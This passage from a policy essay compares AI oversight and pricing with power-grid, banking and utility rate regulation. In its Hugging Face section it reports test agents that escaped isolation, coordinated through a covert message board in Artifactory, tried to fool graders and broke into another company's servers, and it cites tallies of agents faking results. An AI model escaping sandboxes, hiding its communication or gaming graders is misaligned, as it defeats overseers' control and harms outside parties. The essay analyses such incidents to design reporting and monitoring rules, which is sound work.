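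The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so testing the model at any single bank would not reveal the difference. But one bank that sells bonds because of a misunderstanding loses some money, while 100 banks that sell the same bonds on the same morning can cause a panic. Vipra and Korinek's worry about an industry that relies on a single model could therefore come true even if the model's provider met a strict failure threshold and each bank complied with every rule about its own systems.

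The danger is probably smaller than this example suggests. Banks give models different instructions and data, and people still check many decisions. But using several models may help less than it seems to, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

NERC's standards used to require little of small "low-impact" systems, since losing one would hardly matter. FERC (2026) approved stronger controls for them because a coordinated attack could use many at once. FERC estimated a one-time cost of about $34,000 for each of the 406 small companies affected. AI regulators could similarly set safety requirements according to how many customers share a model, even if each customer uses it for something minor.

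Regulators would first need to know which banks use which models. DORA's registers are a promising start because they show which suppliers the banks have in common. If the registers also named the model behind each service, including services from subcontractors, regulators could see, for example, that 80 banks depended on the same model. They could then ask those banks to test it on the same rare scenarios and compare the answers. They would also learn whether the banks' exit plans all named the same backup, which might not have enough capacity if every bank switched to it on the same day.

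### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests OpenAI was running on its own computers. OpenAI had turned off its usual filters to measure how well the models could hack. The main model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was a research prototype never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI intended for customers, was also involved.

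The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In May some of them discovered they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, a storage service for software packages, and then that they could use it to reach the internet. Artifactory crashed on July 4, and OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet.

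METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on that board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks because their target software couldn't be exploited in the required way. They were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

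OpenAI's products kept working throughout, and the intrusion didn't affect its customers' data. A regulator monitoring ChatGPT's uptime would have seen nothing unusual. Within OpenAI, an alert led staff to look into the agents' activity, but they took Artifactory offline and repaired it only after it crashed a week later. The agents had been behaving improperly for weeks before they interrupted a service.

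#### Which grid rules would have helped?

The 35-day patch cycle would have made little difference. OpenAI told Artifactory's developer about the first serious flaw on July 6, one day after finding evidence of the compromise. By July 8, the agents had gotten around the repairs using other, previously unknown flaws, so there was no patch to install.

NERC's rule on network access looks more relevant. It requires a power company to block all traffic into or out of a protected network unless the company has recorded a reason to allow it. OpenAI had a good reason to let Artifactory connect to the internet, since Artifactory had to download packages, but the agents exploited that connection. A strict reviewer might have made OpenAI download the packages in advance and then disconnect Artifactory. But OpenAI could also have followed the rule exactly and still had the intrusion.

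Change control fits even less well, because it assumes that the test environment is safe. A power company tries a new program on a separate computer so that a mistake won't disturb the grid. In this case, the test itself caused the damage, and the model would never have gone into service. Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses are a closer comparison, because they cover the experiment as well as any resulting medicine.

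The most useful part of NERC's approach would have been its monitoring requirement. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

#### When should the reporting clock start?

The banking regimes would not have applied, since no financial company lost a service. Even if regulators had designated OpenAI, its research computers would probably have fallen outside the services they supervised. Exit plans would also have been irrelevant, because nothing stopped working for customers. A reporting deadline is still a useful idea, and the case shows that its effect depends heavily on what triggers it. The table is based on the assumptions that a company must report within 24 hours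 and that the break-in began on July 11.

| What OpenAI knew | Report due | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: staff traced suspicious network scanning to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | June 28 | 13 days before the break-in |
| July 5: staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory | July 6 | 5 days before |
| July 19: an alert led staff to the wider activity | July 20 | 9 days after |

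OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21, so a 24-hour deadline that started with the July 19 alert would have changed very little. An earlier trigger might have prevented the attack, but the June 27 network scanning alert is a doubtful choice. Scanning is unsurprising in a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI's staff saw no need to halt the test. A regulator that received a report for every such alert would soon stop reading them carefully.

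July 5 is a much better trigger for reporting, because by then agents had taken control of a real system that wasn't part of their task. Under NERC's incident standard, CIP-008, a power company must report a successful compromise within one hour and even a failed attempt by the end of the next day. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have reported the Artifactory compromise to a regulator before resuming the tests. The regulator could then have asked whether OpenAI understood why the agents had done it and whether it had closed the security holes they used. At that point, the people in charge of the response did not realize how important the message board was.

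Europe's code of practice for advanced AI comes closer than the banking rules. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. However, the AI Act's duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the market, so it is debatable whether they cover a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that they don't apply because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved.

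#### What a report should contain

A quick first report will usually lack detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) covered complaints that OpenAI's July 21 announcement had left out much of what the agents did. The full technical report followed on August 26, which is about as fast as DORA requires of a bank and reasonable for an investigation on this scale.

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days. They received more than a thousand unedited records but were not asked to check how OpenAI had handled its investigation, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. METR now wants AI companies to track such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent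 root cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. But it worked at OpenAI's invitation, which another company might not extend, while the blackout task force could make recommendations to Congress because it had investigated for two governments.

#### Rules that begin before release

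To cover a case like this, a reliability rule would have to apply based on what a model can do, whether or not anyone is selling it. OpenAI has since adopted some such rules for itself. It requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is far stricter than a 35-day patch cycle, which is appropriate given that the agents rebuilt their message board in a day.

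Like NERC's standards in 2003, these rules are not binding, and OpenAI can relax them if they slow its research too much. A law could make them binding without locking in the details for years. For instance, it could require each developer to file its own pause rule, follow it, and report every time staff overrode it. Under such a law, a regulator would have known on June 28 that OpenAI's staff had seen agents using an improvised message board and let the test continue.

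## Setting a model's price the way electricity rates are set

Safety tests, monitors and backup systems cost money. A power company recovers such costs through prices that a state commission approves in a proceeding called a rate case. If a commission set the prices of AI models this way, its decisions about which costs to count would affect how much providers spent on safety and what they spent it on.

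### How a rate case works

A power company asks for new rates by filing evidence of its costs over a "test year", which may be a recent year or a forecast. The commission's staff, large customers and consumer advocates question the figures. The commission then decides how much money the company needs to collect:

> Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

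The company recovers operating costs, such as wages, fuel and repairs, without any profit. The rate base is the capital it has invested in assets such as power plants, less depreciation. Depreciation spreads the price of each asset over its useful life. The allowed return pays the company's lenders and shareholders.

Suppose an AI provider has $8 billion a year in operating costs, $4 billion in depreciation and $1 billion in taxes. Its rate base is $20 billion, and the commission allows a 9% return, or $1.8 billion. The provider therefore needs $14.8 billion a year in revenue. If customers use 5 quadrillion tokens a year (the word fragments providers use to measure text), the average price is $2.96 per million tokens. This hypothetical provider is fairly small by current standards, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according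 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The commission must also divide the total among different uses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page lists Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. If the commission kept that one-to-five ratio, and the model read 80% of the tokens and wrote the rest, the prices would be $1.64 and $8.22 per million tokens.

A commission can't set the return as low as it likes. Cherry traces "just and reasonable" rates to the medieval doctrine of the just price, which let sellers as well as buyers seek restitution for an unfair bargain. The Constitution now protects the seller, because a rate that is too low amounts to taking the company's property. In *Bluefield* (1923), a West Virginia water case, the Supreme Court held that a utility's return should match what investors earn from businesses with similar risks, and should be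 high enough for the utility to raise capital. It also held that a utility has no right to the profits of a speculative venture. In *Hope* (1944), a natural gas case, the Court added that the overall result matters more than the commission's method.

Businesses with risks similar to an AI provider's are hard to identify. A power company usually has a territory to itself, while a model provider can lose its customers to a better model within months. If investors reasonably demanded 20% instead of 9%, the hypothetical provider's return would be $4 billion and its price $3.40, before any increase in taxes. A commission could justify a lower return by protecting the provider from competitors, but people who want utility regulation because they fear monopoly would be unlikely to welcome that.

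### Costs that are hard to assign

A commission would first have to decide whether training a model is an operating cost or an investment. If it is an operating cost, customers pay for it at once and the provider earns no return. If it is an investment, customers pay for it over several years, plus a return on the unpaid part. The provider shouldn't charge for the same training both ways. In *Hope*, the gas company wanted to add about $17 million to its rate base for well drilling and other work that it had already charged to operating expenses. The commission refused because customers would pay twice, and the Court upheld its order.

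Treating training as an investment could also affect when a provider retires a model. If the provider spreads the cost of a $3 billion training run evenly over three years but retires the model after one, it still has $2 billion to recover. If a commission refused to let it collect the rest, the provider would have a reason to keep an outdated model running. Recovering the full cost over one year would avoid this, but early customers would pay more.

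When several products share one model, the commission must decide how to divide the training cost among them. Suppose a provider spends $3 billion training a model, and its API accounts for 40% of the model's tokens and 70% of its revenue. API customers owe $1.2 billion of the training cost if the commission divides it by tokens, but $2.1 billion if it divides by revenue. A provider whose API is regulated and whose coding tool is not would argue for dividing by revenue, since it could then charge rival toolmakers more while selling its own tool at a low price. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a price squeeze and point out that antitrust law offers little help. When internet companies complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for lines while selling its own retail service at a low price, the Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them.

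Regulators would also have to decide whether providers can charge customers for failed training runs. Two Pennsylvania power companies spent more than $40 million on nuclear plants that they later canceled. The state commission considered the spending prudent, but a state law let companies charge only for plants in use. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) because the companies' overall return was still adequate. A similar rule for AI could be dangerous, because a provider that found a serious flaw in a finished model could recover its costs only by releasing the model anyway. The law should therefore let providers recover prudent spending on models they cancel for safety reasons.

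The $2.96 price also depends on every user paying. If 40% of the tokens went to free users, paying customers would have to cover the whole $14.8 billion through the other 3 quadrillion tokens, at $4.93 per million. A commission might accept the higher price as a way to widen access, or it might treat the free service as advertising and make shareholders pay for it.

### How the formula treats safety spending

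In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated company tends to use too much capital when its allowed return is higher than the return its investors require. Suppose an AI provider can spend $100 million on either expert reviewers or servers, its allowed return on capital is 9%, and its investors would accept 7%. If it hires the reviewers, it recovers their salaries but earns no profit on them. If it buys the servers, it earns $9 million in their first year, $2 million more than its investors require. The provider therefore has a reason to prefer an automated filter running on its own servers, even if the reviewers would catch more dangerous requests.

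The same incentive favors owning chips over renting them, because rent is an operating cost. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A 9% return on the building cost would be about $3.4 billion in the first year.

Economists have found mixed evidence of the Averch-Johnson effect in real utilities, and the effect reverses if the allowed return is too low. Vipra and Korinek warn that political pressure for low prices could cause too little investment or worse quality. The Averch-Johnson effect could help some safety work, such as large automated tests that need a lot of computing power.

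Safety classifiers show how much waste a commission might miss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a 23% increase in computing costs for an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers, which made them less practical to use. The newer design adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. It screens every conversation with a first check that takes little computing because it uses the model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. If running the model costs the invented provider $5 billion a year, the older design adds $1.15 billion, or 23 cents per million tokens, and the newer one adds $50 million, or one cent. But the older design could earn the provider a larger return because it needs more chips.

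#### When safety spending looks imprudent

Commissions try to prevent such waste by barring companies from recovering imprudent costs. They usually ask whether a decision was reasonable given what managers knew at the time. A commission could fairly refuse recovery of the 23% classifier's cost once the provider had an equally good 1% replacement.

Other safety spending is harder to judge. A team that spends $50 million looking for ways to misuse a model may find nothing serious, and a filter that deters attackers leaves little evidence of the attacks it prevented. Consumer advocates, whose job is to keep bills low, might call both wasteful. They might also object to research on the dangers of future models, because it mainly benefits the public and rival companies. If the commission agreed, the provider's shareholders would have to pay for this work, and the provider would probably do less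 of it.

Power companies have some protection from this. The Federal Power Act requires FERC to let them recover the prudent costs of complying with mandatory reliability standards. In 2023 FERC also began letting them spread some voluntary cybersecurity expenses over several years and earn a return on the part not yet recovered, which removes much of the bias toward hardware. An AI law could treat spending on reviewers and outside testers the same way.

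Providers would then want to classify as much spending as possible as safety. For example, Anthropic's filter on rival AI development has both a safety purpose and a commercial one. Customers get nothing from keeping Anthropic's competitors weak, so a commission would have to decide how much of the filter's cost they should pay.

### Who pays for a refusal?

A provider spends money on a request even when the model refuses to answer, because a classifier has to read the request and the model may have started working. Anthropic charges for only some refusals. Its *Refusals and fallback* explains that a request blocked before any output is free if the filter flagged it for cybersecurity or general harm, but is billed at the normal rate if the subject is biology, frontier AI development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer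 pays for everything up to that point. If a weaker model then answers, the customer pays for that too.

The water company's engineer would therefore pay nothing for an immediate cybersecurity refusal. A university laboratory asking about a virus would pay for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer. The filter also reads files and search results, so content the user didn't type can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. At Fable 5's launch price, a laboratory that uploaded 100,000 tokens of research papers would pay about $1 for the refusal.

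Anthropic says it charges for refused requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its filters. The charge is unlikely to deter someone working on a small scale. The request in the documentation's sample refusal has 412 tokens, so trying 300 versions of it at $10 per million tokens would cost about $1.24. Anthropic has a better argument for charging only in the categories where it finds the fewest false positives, since otherwise it would earn more by wrongly refusing more requests.

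A commission applying the "just and reasonable" standard could allow the charge but require a refund when a reviewer finds the request was harmless. It should examine the charge more closely for questions about AI development, because Anthropic is billing potential competitors for questions it refuses to answer.

If refusals are free, other customers pay for them. If refusals made up 1% of the invented provider's tokens and it didn't charge for them, the price of the rest would rise from $2.96 to $2.99, which seems a small increase for not charging people for the filter's errors. Other companies charge differently. OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* says that API customers can run its separate moderation classifier at no charge. On Google's developer forum, a user complained in *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests* that an older Gemini model blocked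 unsafe requests for free, while the newer one writes a refusal that customers must pay for. This is one person's account, but it shows that changing how a model refuses can also raise the price customers pay.

### Prices that fall during the case

State rate cases often take most of a year. This delay matters little when costs change slowly, as they usually do for electricity, but AI costs fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Over a ten-month case, it would fall about 8.5-fold (13 to the power of 10/12). If the commission then approved a price of $2.96, customers might already be able to get the same performance for about 35 cents.

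The size of the drop over ten months is uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so the ten-month drop could be from less than fourfold to about 36-fold. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, or roughly four- to sevenfold over ten months. Even this slower fall would make most of the evidence in a rate case obsolete.

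These figures also measure what customers pay, which may differ from what providers spend. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses. If a provider now sells below cost, a rate case that let it recover its full costs could raise its price.

#### Why the newest model does not get 13 times cheaper

Roodman and Bye fix a level of performance and look for the cheapest model that reaches it. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a hard science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. A customer who wants the best model available, however, is buying a level of performance that keeps rising.

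The cost of finishing a task can rise even while the price per token falls. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks has been growing between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and produce more text while reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran a version of o3 on one set of puzzles.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the November model costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. Fable 5 also cost $10 and $50 in June, so the list price of Anthropic's best public model fell by 20% in five months. If the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold a year, it would have fallen by about two-thirds over the same period.

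A commission would be least useful for levels of performance that older models already reached, where prices are falling quickly without regulation. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the fall to competition, because prices fell faster for closed models than for open-weight ones, which have always had thin profit margins. Customers who need the newest model have a better claim to protection, but the commission would have to set a price before the provider replaces that model.

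### Price caps

Under a price cap, the regulator doesn't have to calculate all of a company's costs. The regulator sets a starting price and lets it rise each year by the rate of inflation minus a percentage, usually called X, for expected efficiency gains. Britain used this method for its telephone company after privatizing it in 1984. Until the next review, the company keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to become more efficient.

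Choosing X for AI would be extremely difficult. A 13-fold annual fall is a price cut of about 92%, while Anthropic's list price fell by about 41% a year. If the regulator set X at 92% for the newest model, the provider might stop offering it. If X were 3%, the cap would fall so much more slowly than market prices that it would rarely constrain them.

A cap would reward replacing a 23% classifier with a 1% one, which is an improvement if the new classifier works as well. But it would equally reward laying off the people who check the classifier's mistakes. If the hypothetical provider cut $200 million from its safety budget, its $1.8 billion return would grow by 11% before taxes, and customers might not notice the cut for years. In an ordinary rate case, the saving would eventually go to customers.

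One remedy is to leave legally required safety spending outside the price cap, so that the provider can't profit by cutting it. Auditors would then have to check that the provider spent the money on safety. The regulator could also set maximum failure rates and fine providers more than they save by exceeding them.

The regulator also has to choose carefully which price to cap. Under a cap on the price per token, a provider could earn more by making its model write longer answers. Under a cap on the price of a monthly subscription, it could save money by making the model reason less before answering or by quietly passing questions to a cheaper model. A kilowatt-hour is a fixed amount of energy, but an AI provider can change how much useful work a customer gets from a million tokens.

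### Published prices and equal prices

Providers already publish many of their prices. A disclosure law could also require them to publish the discounts that large customers negotiate, the charges for refusals and the price of a fallback answer. The software firm behind the water company's assistant could then estimate its costs before choosing a model. Such a law would be cheap and quick to introduce, but it would carry the same risk of weakening price competition as telephone tariffs did.

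A ban on discriminatory prices would go further without requiring a commission to calculate anyone's costs. Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal prices essential to any rule on equal access, because a provider could otherwise accept a rival as a customer but charge it more than it could afford. The ban should still allow discounts that reflect lower costs. For instance, a customer who can wait until night for an answer lets the provider use chips that would otherwise be idle.

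The rule would also affect vetted access. Checking a laboratory's identity and security costs money, so a provider could reasonably charge for it. If the check costs $2,000 and the provider charges $200,000, the fee would keep small laboratories on the more restricted model even though they pose no greater danger than large ones. A regulator could limit the fee to the cost of the check, which is much easier to calculate than the cost of the model.

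Vipra and Korinek mention another option, in which a dominant provider sets its own prices but needs a regulator's approval. To be quick enough for AI, approval would have to be automatic unless the regulator objected within a few days.

### A subsidized basic service

None of these rules helps someone who can't afford even a fair price. American telephone companies pay a share of their interstate and international revenue into the federal Universal Service Fund and generally add the charge to customers' bills. The fund supports service in rural areas that are expensive to serve, discounts for poor households, and connections for schools, libraries and rural health care providers.

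A similar fund for AI could be fairly small. Giving 20 million people a $5 monthly credit would cost $1.2 billion a year, or 1.2% of revenue for an industry earning $100 billion a year. A levy on the whole industry would be safer than one on a single product. In 2025 the telephone charge exceeded a third of the revenue it applied to, largely because that revenue had been shrinking.

Regulators could instead hide the subsidy in ordinary rates by charging businesses more so that households pay less, as they long did for telephones. Cherry explains that competition makes this difficult, which increases the pressure to use an explicit fund. A rival can offer the overcharged businesses a lower price, leaving the original company with nobody to pay for the subsidy. But explicit charges are unpopular, and low household rates are politically very hard to withdraw. A government should therefore be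 fairly sure it wants to subsidize AI permanently before it starts.

The fund would also need to define the basic service. A fixed level of performance would soon cost very little, but recipients would fall further behind everyone else, so the level should rise each year. If the fund paid providers only for completed answers, they would have a reason to refuse fewer requests, including ones they should refuse. A flat monthly payment would avoid that, but the fund would have to check that subsidized users weren't getting shorter answers or stricter filters than paying customers of the same model.

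Governments have mostly considered or funded narrower versions of this idea. Estonia's AI Leap program, a partnership between the state and private companies, began giving upper-secondary students access to AI tools in September 2025. That year a British minister talked to Sam Altman about buying every resident a premium ChatGPT subscription, reportedly for as much as £2 billion, but the government did not pursue it.
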